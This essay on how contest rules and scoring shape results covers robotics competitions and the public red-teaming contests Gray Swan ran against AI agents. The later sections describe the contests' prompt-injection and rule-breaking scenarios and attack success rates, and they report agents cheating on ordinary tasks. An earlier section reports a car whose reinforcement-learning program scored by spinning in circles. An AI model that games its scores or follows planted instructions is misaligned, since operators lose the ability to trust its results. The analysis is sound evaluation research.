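In 2015 the committee replaced the step-by-step tests in the first stage of the contest with tests of individual abilities, such as navigation, following a person, handling objects and understanding speech. One further test combined several abilities. Each robot ran each ability test three times, and its score was the average of its best two runs. A robot could therefore have one unlucky run without losing points, but it needed two good runs for a high score.

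Matamoros and colleagues report that overall performance rose immediately in 2016, and they credit the new tests with showing teams their own weaknesses. The results for individual abilities are more mixed. Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019), in *RoboCup@Home*, give the five best scores in each test as a share of the available points:

| Test | Best score, 2015 | Best score, 2016 | Average of top five, 2015 | Average of top five, 2016 |
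|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 23.5% | 62.0% | 16.7% | 28.9% |
| Manipulation | 42.5% | 26.3% | 23.4% | 12.4% |
| Speech and audio | 86.7% | 86.7% | 75.3% | 72.8% |

Navigation scores improved a lot, speech scores hardly changed, and manipulation scores fell by almost half. The new format may well have helped, but these scores can't show how much, because teams had also had another year to work on their robots and the organizers had adjusted the tests.

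Because results improved in 2016, the committee raised the difficulty again in 2017. It also split the league into three that year, two of them for teams using identical commercial robots, and several experienced teams moved to those two. Results in 2017 were among the lowest in the league's history. The best team in a test of storing groceries earned 6.0% of the points, and hardly any team tried to move an object. The low scores do not show that household robots had become less capable, because the tests got harder just as some of the strongest teams left.

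### Chasing points

Matamoros and colleagues also think that the new format encouraged "score chasing". From 2015 the organizers added many challenges to the second stage, including some meant to entice teams, such as pouring a drink or describing an unfamiliar object. They also let robots skip a goal or receive help, so that one failure no longer ended a test. Teams responded by collecting the easy points and ignoring the new challenges, even when the organizers offered more points for them.

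A bigger reward may not be enough to get teams to try a new goal. Suppose a robot can spend its time on an easy goal worth 20 points, which it reaches 80% of the time, or on a new one worth 100 points, which it reaches 5% of the time. The easy goal yields 16 points on average and the new one yields 5. Doubling the reward for the new goal raises its average only to 10. The organizers would have to offer more than 320 points for the new goal to be the better choice, and a single lucky success could then decide the contest.

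This was a mild form of rule-gaming, since the robots actually did the things they got points for, but a team could reach a high total with a narrow set of easy skills. The change also had benefits that don't appear in a rulebook. Matamoros and colleagues say that audiences enjoyed the contest more and that frustration among teams almost disappeared.

Teams had already shown that some of the harder tasks were possible. Between 2010 and 2014, NimbRo, a three-time champion, gave open demonstrations in which its robot poured pancake mix into a pan and helped a person carry a table. The organizers later put many such tasks into the regular tests, but few teams attempted them. Referees suspect that teams could make last-minute adjustments before a demonstration, and that these were often decisive. If so, the demonstrations showed what a robot could do after its team had prepared it for one scene,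 much like the lab videos Behnke distrusted.

Some smaller rules were more clearly meant to discourage tricks. When robots had to state a person's gender, a robot that guessed could expect to be right about half the time. The organizers deducted points for wrong answers, so a guess could lose points, and they accepted "unknown" as an answer. The cap on reports in the Subterranean Challenge also discouraged guessing.

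Other rules made a test easier to run but less like conditions in a home. Robots had trouble understanding spoken commands, so in 2016 the organizers supplied a program that generated commands for the operators to read aloud word for word. Teams could prepare for the kinds of sentence the program produced, but someone at home might phrase the same request in a way the program never would.

### When is a collision a violation?

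The league changed its collision rules at least twice. At first, a robot earned a bonus if it hit nothing. Once the organizers considered obstacle avoidance mostly solved, they ended the test at a robot's first collision. A robot that bumped a chair early on would have lost only the bonus under the old rule, but under the new one it could earn no more points.

The stricter rule gave teams a strong reason to avoid contact, but some contact is useful. For example, a person carrying a tray may push a door open with a hip. The organizers later allowed similar contact by robots, which they call functional touching. They also encouraged teams to make their robots avoid small or shiny objects that are hard to detect. By 2017 no team had tried functional touching, perhaps because it is difficult or because teams would rather not depend on a referee to tell a deliberate push from a collision.

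These changes also affect what a clean record means. In a year with a bonus for avoiding collisions, a robot that finished without one may have been careful, or its team may have accepted a slower run to earn the bonus. In a year when collisions ended the test, any robot that finished had a clean record by definition. Comparing the two years would require the number of collisions per run, including runs the referees stopped.

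Organizers can also lose information when they drop a task. In 2014 robots could follow a person into and out of an elevator and go around a crowd that blocked their view. The tests have not included elevators or crowds since 2015, and Matamoros and colleagues write that it is unclear whether robots can still do these things.

### A car that drove in circles

The first AI Driving Olympics, in 2018, had a much cruder loophole. Its main task was to keep a small robot car in the right-hand lane of a model town, first in simulation and then on a real track. The organizers, Zilly, Tani and colleagues (2019), explain in *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* that the score for distance traveled at first depended only on the car's speed, not on its progress along the lane. In the version of the task with obstacles, one entry got a high score by spinning in a circle.

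If such a car circled at 0.3 m/s for a minute, it would earn 18 m without leaving its starting place, so the score clearly did not measure driving. The circling isn't evidence that the team meant to cheat, because the entry had learned to drive by reinforcement learning and nobody needed to plan the trick.

The organizers changed the formula to count only progress along the correct lane, so cars gained no distance by circling or driving in the opposite lane. But they still ranked cars by distance first and used time outside the permitted area only as one of several tie-breakers. A car that left the lane and came back could therefore still beat one that kept to the lane better but covered less distance.

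Zilly and colleagues admit changing the rules too often and too close to the end of the contest. They found it "surprisingly difficult" to write a scoring formula that encouraged the driving they wanted. A late change hurts a team that spent weeks improving its score under the old formula, even if that team did nothing wrong. Keeping the old formula would have been worse here, because a spinning car might have reached the final. For the next edition, they planned to settle the rules early and add hidden tests.

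The organizers had reason to want hidden tests, because the simulator evaluated each entry on only one map and any user could download another's entry and resubmit it. They knew of no one who had done so during the contest.

After the organizers repaired the distance formula, the simulator was still not a good guide to real driving. The five best entries from the simulation each drove a real car from five starting positions in the live final. In 24 of the 25 runs, the car covered three road tiles or fewer before leaving the lane. The winner, Wei Gao, covered 18 tiles in total, 12 of them in a single run. Without that round for all five, Jon Plante would have won by eight tiles to six.

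The organizers' lane-following program had worked on the real cars since 2016 but did badly in the simulator. Entries that did well in the simulator failed on the real cars. Zilly and colleagues mention the lighting and the cheering crowd as likely reasons, and think some finalists had overfitted to the simulation. A team could therefore follow the corrected rules honestly and still produce a program that could drive only in the simulator.

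### Four versions of the desert race

DARPA changed the rules for its first desert race several times before any robot had started. Team Overbot's *Public document archive* preserves four versions, from late 2002 to April 1, 2003. These drafts reflect the problems DARPA expected and what potential entrants told it, rather than tricks it had seen in the race.

| Version | If a vehicle left the route | Other traffic on the route | Time limit for the prize |
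|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2002 | Disqualification | DARPA will clear it | Not yet set |
| February 14, 2003 | An unspecified penalty | DARPA will try to clear it | Not yet set |
| February 24, 2003 | Time penalty or disqualification | DARPA intends to clear it but gives no guarantee | 6 hours |
| April 1, 2003 | Disqualification | DARPA intends to clear it but gives no guarantee | 10 hours |

In less than two months, DARPA softened the penalty for leaving the route and then made it strict again, without explaining why. With a time penalty, a team could have weighed it against the time a shortcut saved. DARPA removed that option in the April rules by making disqualification the only penalty. It also made speeding a ground for disqualification, though the February 24 draft had set a lesser penalty for it.

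DARPA never meant the race to test knowledge of traffic law. In the late-2002 version of its *Administrative Details*, DARPA exempted vehicles from traffic signs, signals and rules, and promised to keep other motor vehicles off the course. The February 14 version kept the exemption but dropped the promise, so vehicles had to show that they could avoid collisions. The goal in the first version was for a vehicle to complete the course as fast as possible. In the second, DARPA added that the vehicle was also to "demonstrate intelligent autonomous behavior".

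In the February 24 draft, DARPA described the kind of entry it wanted to keep out, a huge vehicle that drives in a straight line and climbs over or smashes whatever is in the way. Such a vehicle might have won under the original wording with hardly any ability to perceive its surroundings. DARPA banned designs that relied on crushing obstacles or pushing them aside, and in April it added that vehicles had to be able to avoid any obstacle, moving or still.

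A rule can ban a type of design without penalizing each collision. In the 2004 race, the Red Team's Sandstorm pushed over a fence post and lost only time. That may have been consistent with the rules, since the April version excused minor and unavoidable damage, and DARPA may have revised it again before the race. Either way, teams could not have known from the ban alone how officials would treat a knocked-over post.

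The longer time limit probably did more to allow careful driving. The February 14 draft put the route at about 250 miles, which would have required an average speed of 42 mph over six hours but only 25 mph over ten. DARPA said the April revision reflected comments from potential entrants. The prize still went to the fastest finisher, so a team that expected strong rivals had a reason to go faster than the time limit required.

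DARPA also took over the emergency stop. Under the earlier drafts, each team supplied a chase vehicle that carried a judge and at least one team member. A team that stopped its robot to prevent a mistake lost its chance at the $1 million prize, so a team member who saw the robot heading for a ditch would have had a financial reason to wait. Under the April rules, DARPA officials, who had no stake in which team won, followed the robots and operated the stop.

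One change made it easier to prepare for a particular course. The first two drafts let teams load only commercially available maps and images into their vehicles. The February 24 draft and the April rules omitted that restriction. The April rules did ban surveying the route, but only during the last two hours before the start. Under the earlier wording, the Red Team probably could not have used the routes it had recorded by driving them.

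In April, DARPA also gave its chief judge the right to change the rules at any time. Its stated reasons included excluding approaches that could win the prize without showing the achievement DARPA wanted, and admitting promising ideas that the rules had accidentally barred. This power lets officials close a loophole as soon as they find it, but teams have to trust them not to treat a good idea as a loophole. DARPA invited teams to ask in advance whether a doubtful tactic was allowed and promised not to share confidential questions with rivals. It also required the winning team to certify that it had followed every rule.

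### The same penalties on a different course

The Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition (IGVC), a student contest in Michigan, changed the conditions of its main event and left the penalties alone. Small vehicles drive themselves between painted or taped lines and around construction barrels at up to 5 mph. The rules for 2020 are in IGVC's *Official Competition Details, Rules and Format* (2019), and those for 2026 are in IGVC's *Official Competition Details, Rules and Format* (2025). Both contain the same table of what they call traffic violations:

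| Violation | Deduction | Does it end the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the course completely | 10 ft | Yes |
| Crashing into an obstacle and moving it | 10 ft | Yes |
| Crossing the boundary with part of the vehicle | 5 ft | No |
| Touching an obstacle | 5 ft | No |
| Blocking the course for over a minute | 5 ft | Yes |
| Emergency stop by the team | 10 ft | Yes |
| Emergency stop by a judge | None | Yes |

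Judges rank vehicles that finish by time and the rest by distance. Touching a barrel carries a 5 ft penalty. For a vehicle that finishes, each foot becomes a second, so the touch adds 5 s to its time. A vehicle that doesn't finish loses 5 ft of distance instead, which it can cover in 0.7 s at top speed. Teams that don't expect to finish therefore have much less reason to avoid touching barrels.

The penalties for stopping can give a team a higher score for letting its vehicle crash than for stopping it. Suppose a vehicle has covered 200 ft and is heading for a barrel 8 ft away. It scores 190 ft if its team stops it at once, 198 ft if the team lets it crash, and 200 ft if a judge stops it at once. A team that cares only about its score would leave the emergency stop alone and hope that a judge stops the vehicle. Judges can disqualify a vehicle that looks dangerous, which limits how far a team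 can exploit this.

Both rulebooks also contain what looks like a drafting error. They define a finisher's score as its time "minus any ticket deductions" and give the win to the shortest adjusted time. Under a literal reading, a vehicle would improve its result by touching barrels. Judges presumably add the penalties, as the organizers clearly intended. The organizers did correct another error nearby, where the 2020 rules had given both six and ten minutes as the time limit. A clause may therefore survive several editions because nobody has tried to exploit it, rather than because it works well.

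The competition conditions behind this table changed a great deal between 2020 and 2026. For 2020, the organizers encouraged teams to map the course and use the map to do better. For 2026, they banned mapping and memorizing the course, and told judges to alter it between runs so that a stored map would be useless. They also moved the event from grass to asphalt, shortened the course from about 600 to 500 ft, and raised the maximum number of runs per team from six to ten.

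The two changes make sense together because more runs would have given a team more chances to learn a fixed course, though the rulebook does not link them. A vehicle with 5 ft of penalties in 2020 could have followed a map from its earlier runs, while one with the same penalties in 2026 should have had to detect the lines and barrels as it drove.

### Comparing one year with another

Revisions like these can make a contest a better test, but they also make its results harder to compare across years. Matamoros and colleagues conclude that RoboCup@Home's scores can't be used to measure the league's progress, because the organizers adjust the rules, points and difficulty every year and referees may not judge consistently. Instead, they compare what robots could do in different years. In 2007, a robot drove straight toward a marked box on the floor and tried to pick it up. In 2013, another opened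 a bottle of beer and handed it to the league's founder. That is real progress, but comparing memorable moments doesn't show how reliably the later robot could repeat the task.

Organizers of software contests have a better option because they can keep the entries and rescore them. The AI Driving Olympics stored each entry with the software it needed, so it could still be run after the contest. The organizers could score every old entry under a new formula and publish both rankings, which would show how much of a change in the rankings came from the rules. CARLA's organizers changed their formula in version 2.1 and could only warn people not to compare old and new scores. Rescoring preserves the comparison, though it doesn't make a late change fair to teams that had worked toward the old formula. To do this with physical robots, organizers would need the same machines in working order a year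 later.

Organizers can also keep one part of a contest fixed while they revise the rest. That is easier when they score whole tasks and single functions separately, as the European RoCKIn robot contests did. In a function test, a robot might only have to recognize a set of objects, while in a task test it has to find a cup, pick it up and bring it to someone. Organizers can repeat the recognition test unchanged for several years while varying the apartment and the errand. Separate scores also help teams diagnose failures. If a robot recognizes every cup but rarely delivers one, its team knows to look at the other steps or at how the steps fit together.

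IGVC uses a similar split in its Self-Drive event, which imitates ordinary road driving. The 2026 rules offer up to 1,600 points for 16 separate functions, such as parking and stopping for a pedestrian, and up to 2,100 for a full course that combines most of them. For the stop-sign function, a car must classify three signs correctly, and some may be fakes. Because the rules mention earlier fakes that read "Soup" and "IGVC", a careful team will train on those, and judges will need new ones.

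A serious weakness of the function tests is that teams may repeat each one as often as they like and keep the best score. A car that passes a test one time in five has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts and getting full marks. Under RoboCup@Home's rule of averaging the best two of three runs, the same car would average about 30% of the points. Organizers should publish the number of failed attempts, which matters more than the best attempt for a function like stopping for a pedestrian.

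IGVC also adds the two parts to rank the teams. A car with 1,600 points for functions and 900 for the full course ties with one that has 1,000 and 1,500, and the tie goes to the car with the faster time on the full course. The first car can perform every function once, in isolation, while the second is better at driving. This difference seems worth reporting, because RoboCup@Home's results on tests that combined several abilities got worse after the league began to test abilities separately.

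## Public contests to make AI agents break their rules

RoboCup@Home and DARPA revised their rules to discourage tricks, but a newer kind of contest rewards people for finding them. AI companies supply agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email and databases, and members of the public compete for prizes by getting the agents to break their operators' rules. The organizers rank the models by how often they break the rules. Testing a system by attacking it is called red teaming.

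### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Gray Swan, an AI security company, held the Agent Red Teaming Challenge from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs helped raise the prize fund to $171,800. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), participants attacked 22 models, identified only by code names, in 44 simulated deployments that the organizers released in four waves.

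Each scenario had its own tools, rules and target violation. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records but permission to open only the current user's, and participants had to obtain someone else's. In another, the agent sold insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and participants had to get it to charge at least $350. Other scenarios involved prohibited content or forbidden actions. Participants could attack by talking to the agent or by planting instructions in material it would read, such as a log file.

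An automated judge gave a quick verdict on each claimed success, and participants could appeal to human experts at the UK institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded, or one in 29. Every model broke its rules in every scenario. Gray Swan (2025) calculated each model's rate by dividing the successes against it by the number of chats. These are six of the 22:

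| Model | Chats | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

The first model in the table also had the lowest rate in the contest, and the last had the highest. Seven others, which placed between ninth and eighteenth, appear only under code names because their labs asked for anonymity. Outsiders therefore can't use almost a third of the ranking.

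Zou and colleagues found only a limited correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. For example, GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its attack success rate was slightly higher, at 2.58%.

The rate also weights every violation equally. Doing all of a student's homework, which Gray Swan says was among the forbidden outputs, counts as much as disclosing a stranger's medical records. An agent that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. Gray Swan also measured excessive refusals and gave prizes for finding them, but they do not affect the ranking.

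### The same results as a small rate and a large one

The 1.47% rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 77% chance of at least one success against the best model and a 99.9% chance against the worst. The fourfold difference between the models' rates matters a good deal for a single attempt but hardly at all if the attacker can keep trying.

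Zou and colleagues found something similar when they selected 4,700 successful attacks and reran them on 19 models. With one query per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, most models broke them in close to 100%. These figures are higher than the contest's because the researchers reran only attacks that had already succeeded.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers who compare success rates from single tries with success rates from repeated tries. In one published comparison, an attack method got 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the rival method got one scored try. A method that works on 1% of tries would succeed on 98% of requests if it had 392 tries at each.

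Success rates also depend on the denominator. In a later Gray Swan contest, participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Zou and colleagues also report an average rate of 12.7% for the 2025 contest. This may be a share of submissions, but it can't be a share of all chats, because no model exceeded 6.5% on that measure. Indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones (27.1% versus 5.7%), whichever denominator those rates use.

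Errors by the judge can also make equally vulnerable models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems against which attacks succeed 50% of the time. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still report 46% for the first and 60% for the second, if it tends to miss real violations by the first and flag harmless answers by the second.

Appeals correct only some of these errors. Participants have a reason to appeal when the judge misses a success, but nobody competing for a prize would appeal when the judge wrongly accepts one. Zou and colleagues applied a stricter automated judge afterward, when they picked attacks for their benchmark, but the published rates come from the contest itself.

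### Who attacks, and for what reward

Gray Swan ranked participants by the number of unique breaks. Five people tied for first with 924 each and were ordered by speed. Since 924 is 21 models times 44 scenarios (or 22 times 42), the five had probably broken every available combination. The best attackers could apparently get past nearly every model in nearly every scenario, and the models differed mainly in how long they took to break.

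If a second success on the same combination earned nothing, the prize rules would also have lowered the success rates. For example, if one participant breaks an agent on the second try and moves on, while another gives up after 50 tries, their combined rate is one success in 52 attempts, or 1.9%, even though a skilled attacker needed only two. Prizes for speed, for the first break of a combination and for newcomers would also have changed who attacked what and when.

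Even when two agents face the same number of attempts, their results depend on the mix of skill among the attackers. Suppose the agents are equally weak, and experts break either one in 10% of attempts and novices in 1%. If experts make half the attempts on one agent, its break rate is 5.5%. If they make a tenth of the attempts on the other, its rate is 1.9%, and it looks almost three times as safe. Hiding the models' names helps because participants can't choose a target by its reputation, but they can still learn by trial which agents are easy to break.

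A model's attack success rate also depends on when it enters the contest. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its rate, because participants had already practiced for weeks and could try attacks that had worked elsewhere. Suppose attackers succeed in 1% of attempts in the first week, and in 2%, 3% and 4% in the next three. A model that receives the same number of attempts each week ends up with a rate of 2.5%, while an equally resistant model that joins only for the last week gets 4%.

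Nobody has published an estimate of how large this effect was for o3, which ranked sixth with a rate of 2.50%. Treating its 13,958 chats as independent trials gives a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point either way, which covers every place from fourth to eighth. The real margin is wider because people reused what worked, so the chats were not independent.

### A second contest, with fewer attempts

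*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor contest that used only planted instructions. It had 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply met further conditions, which normally included giving the user no sign that anything was wrong. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

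The organizers took more care to spread the attacks evenly. Each participant saw the models under different random names, and the model selected by default was effectively random. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and models that faced more people did not have clearly higher rates of successful attacks. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace, suggesting that joining late would have made little difference in this contest. But for several models the pace picked up after a few thousand attempts, possibly because someone found an attack that worked widely.

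The 50 most active participants still accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, several models might have looked safer, even though the models themselves would have been the same.

Claude Opus 4.5's low rate is hard to interpret. Participants broke it in only 13 of 37 scenarios, whereas every model in the 2025 contest had failed in every scenario. The difference could reflect real progress, but Opus also received fewer attempts. It received about 12,000, or 325 per scenario, compared with about 2,500 per scenario for the best model of 2025. With eight times as many attempts, people might have broken Opus in many more scenarios. The 2026 contest also restricted attackers more, since attacks had to work in a single turn and usually had to stay hidden from the user.

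Opus's low rate compared with other models in the same contest is better evidence. Opus received fewer attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 19,600, but that can't easily explain a seventeenfold difference in successes per attempt. The attacks that broke Opus were also unusually strong, working 44% to 81% of the time when Dziemian and colleagues ran them on the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

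CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help people choose a model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped with the analysis. It values contests because real attackers, unlike a fixed list of old attacks, adapt to each defense. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a more modest use of red teaming as an existence proof. One success shows that an agent can break a rule, however the organizers chose the participants or counted the attempts.

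### Attackers and ordinary users

How often an agent breaks rules under attack is a poor measure of how often it breaks them in normal work. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 emails a month, one of which contains a serious attack, and 1.5% of such attacks succeed. Attacks would make it break a rule about once in five and a half years. If it also breaks a rule by mistake in one of every 1,000 ordinary emails, that adds about ten violations a month. A contest in which everyone attacks would miss most of that agent's violations. For an agent that strangers can attack all day, attacks could easily cause most of the violations.

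The second contest also made things easier for attackers. They saw the conversation in advance and knew which action to cause, and the organizers asked companies to switch off the filters that some normally run around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack. This is reasonable for an average attacker, but a better one could succeed more often, and an attacker with several turns might do more damage.

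*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observed ordinary use of AI applications as well as attacks on them. Five organizations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals around a diet, and planning trips. NIST tested them with scripted prompts, red teaming (deliberate attacks), and field testing, in which people used the application for its intended purpose.

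Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the red teaming was open to any adult living in the United States and that 457 people enrolled. They argue that companies' own testers are often too similar to one another and tend to look for harms that developers have already listed. Broad recruitment can reveal problems that specialists miss, such as a recipe that breaks a less familiar dietary rule. But it also brings in people with little practice at attacking, so a low rate of successful attacks from a broad group is weak evidence that an expert would fail.

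The harms were deliberately mild, with TV spoilers standing in for private or dangerous information. An application that withholds spoilers may not protect medical records equally well. NIST also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, so an application would not have scored well by refusing every request.

For three of the applications, NIST (2025) gives scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. These are the scores on the question of whether the application had violated its guardrails:

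| Application | Scripted prompts | Under attack | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| TV guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each had a different task. Each application scored worse with attackers than with ordinary users. But the gap was small for the trip planner and large for the other two, so no fixed adjustment converts a score under attack into one for ordinary use. The meal planner did worst on the scripted prompts, which contained no attacks.

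The overall scores are harder to interpret. The TV guide scored worse in ordinary use (4.29) than under attack (3.55), where higher is worse. The difference came mostly from users' answers to a questionnaire, and NIST had asked ordinary users and attackers different questions. Annotators also found it difficult to decide what counted as a violation, and in one set of 741 such judgments they could not tell in 111 cases.

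### Cultural bias and leaked secrets in Singapore

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tested four language models for a different harm, cultural stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that 54 experts from nine Asia-Pacific countries and more than 300 people online took part. IMDA told the red teamers to write as a well-meaning user would. During the half-day challenge they collected 1,335 biased answers, 86.1% of which took only one prompt each.

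IMDA concludes that bias is not uncommon in everyday use, though it calls its findings indicative. The examples support this conclusion up to a point, since people do ask which city in a country is the richest. But someone who earns points for finding bias will choose such questions more often than an ordinary user. The 86.1% figure has a similar problem, because the organizers deliberately rewarded single-prompt successes, which are easier to turn into a benchmark. IMDA also reports that 69.4% of the successes came from prompts in regional languages, but we can't calculate violation rates from this share without knowing how many prompts were tried in each language.

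A second edition in January 2026 provided a better comparison between languages. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 invited experts from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from simulated applications. They faced the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language. IMDA sorted the attacks into four broad types and calculated a success rate per attempt for each:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
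|---|---|---|
| Exploiting gaps between languages | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Exploiting how the model breaks up text | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Using social or cultural pressure | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Reframing the task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

The regional versions did much worse against one type of attack, somewhat worse against another, about the same against a third and better against social pressure. IMDA concludes that applications need extra safeguards in regional languages, which seems right for some kinds of attack. But the experts did the same tasks in both languages, so what they learned in one may have helped them in the other. The first person to solve a task also got the most points, which rewarded quick solutions over careful exploration.

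All these rates are more than twice any model's overall rate per attempt in the Gray Swan contests. The organizers had built the applications as puzzles, some of them easy, with a secret to find in each, so the higher rates don't show that Singapore's participants were better or that its models were worse. The red teamers also found that the same prompt could leak the secret on one try and fail on another, so a single test can't show that an application is safe.

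### Old attacks on newer models

Reusing scenarios creates the same problem as reusing a driving course. A lab can train its next model on the attacks that worked on the last one, and the new model may then resist those attacks but not new ones. Zou and colleagues planned to keep their benchmark as a private leaderboard and update it through later contests. Dziemian and colleagues published the scenarios and testing software but withheld most of the attacks, releasing only 95 that had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models.

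Participating labs, however, received the complete attack data on their own models and on models with public weights. They need this data to fix weaknesses, but a lower success rate for the same attacks later could come from training on them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which by late 2026 covered 78 model releases and drew its attacks from 19 contests, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

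In the 2026 paper, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The attacks worked 45% of the time on the older model and 16% of the time on the newer one. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, since 344 of the attacks were included because they had already broken it. But even if all 344 worked again, the success rate on the remaining attacks was about 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most about 18% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model was still more resistant to these old attacks.

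It is less clear whether Gemini 3 Pro would also do better against new attacks, because nobody in the contest had tried to find its particular weaknesses. To find out, organizers would have to enter both models in a new contest with new scenarios and compare the gap between them with the gap on the old attacks. Neither Gray Swan paper reports such a test. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 contests wouldn't settle the question, because the models, scenarios, rules and participants all changed.

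Dziemian and colleagues intend to repeat their contest with new scenarios and current models each time. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that in October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform for attacks on AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes. If the organizers keep a few older models in each round, they will be able to distinguish improvements in the models from changes in the contest.

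Other designs make the attackers' effort part of the result. In the *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), five university teams built automated attackers and five built safe coding assistants, so the defenders faced opponents that were also trying to win. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, that cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. A price is easier to interpret than a success rate, since a model can't get a high price simply because hardly anyone has attacked it. But the price still measures only what determined attackers can do.

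Gray Swan's tracker also includes a test without an attacker, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. An agent could resist every attack in a contest and still break rules this often without being attacked.
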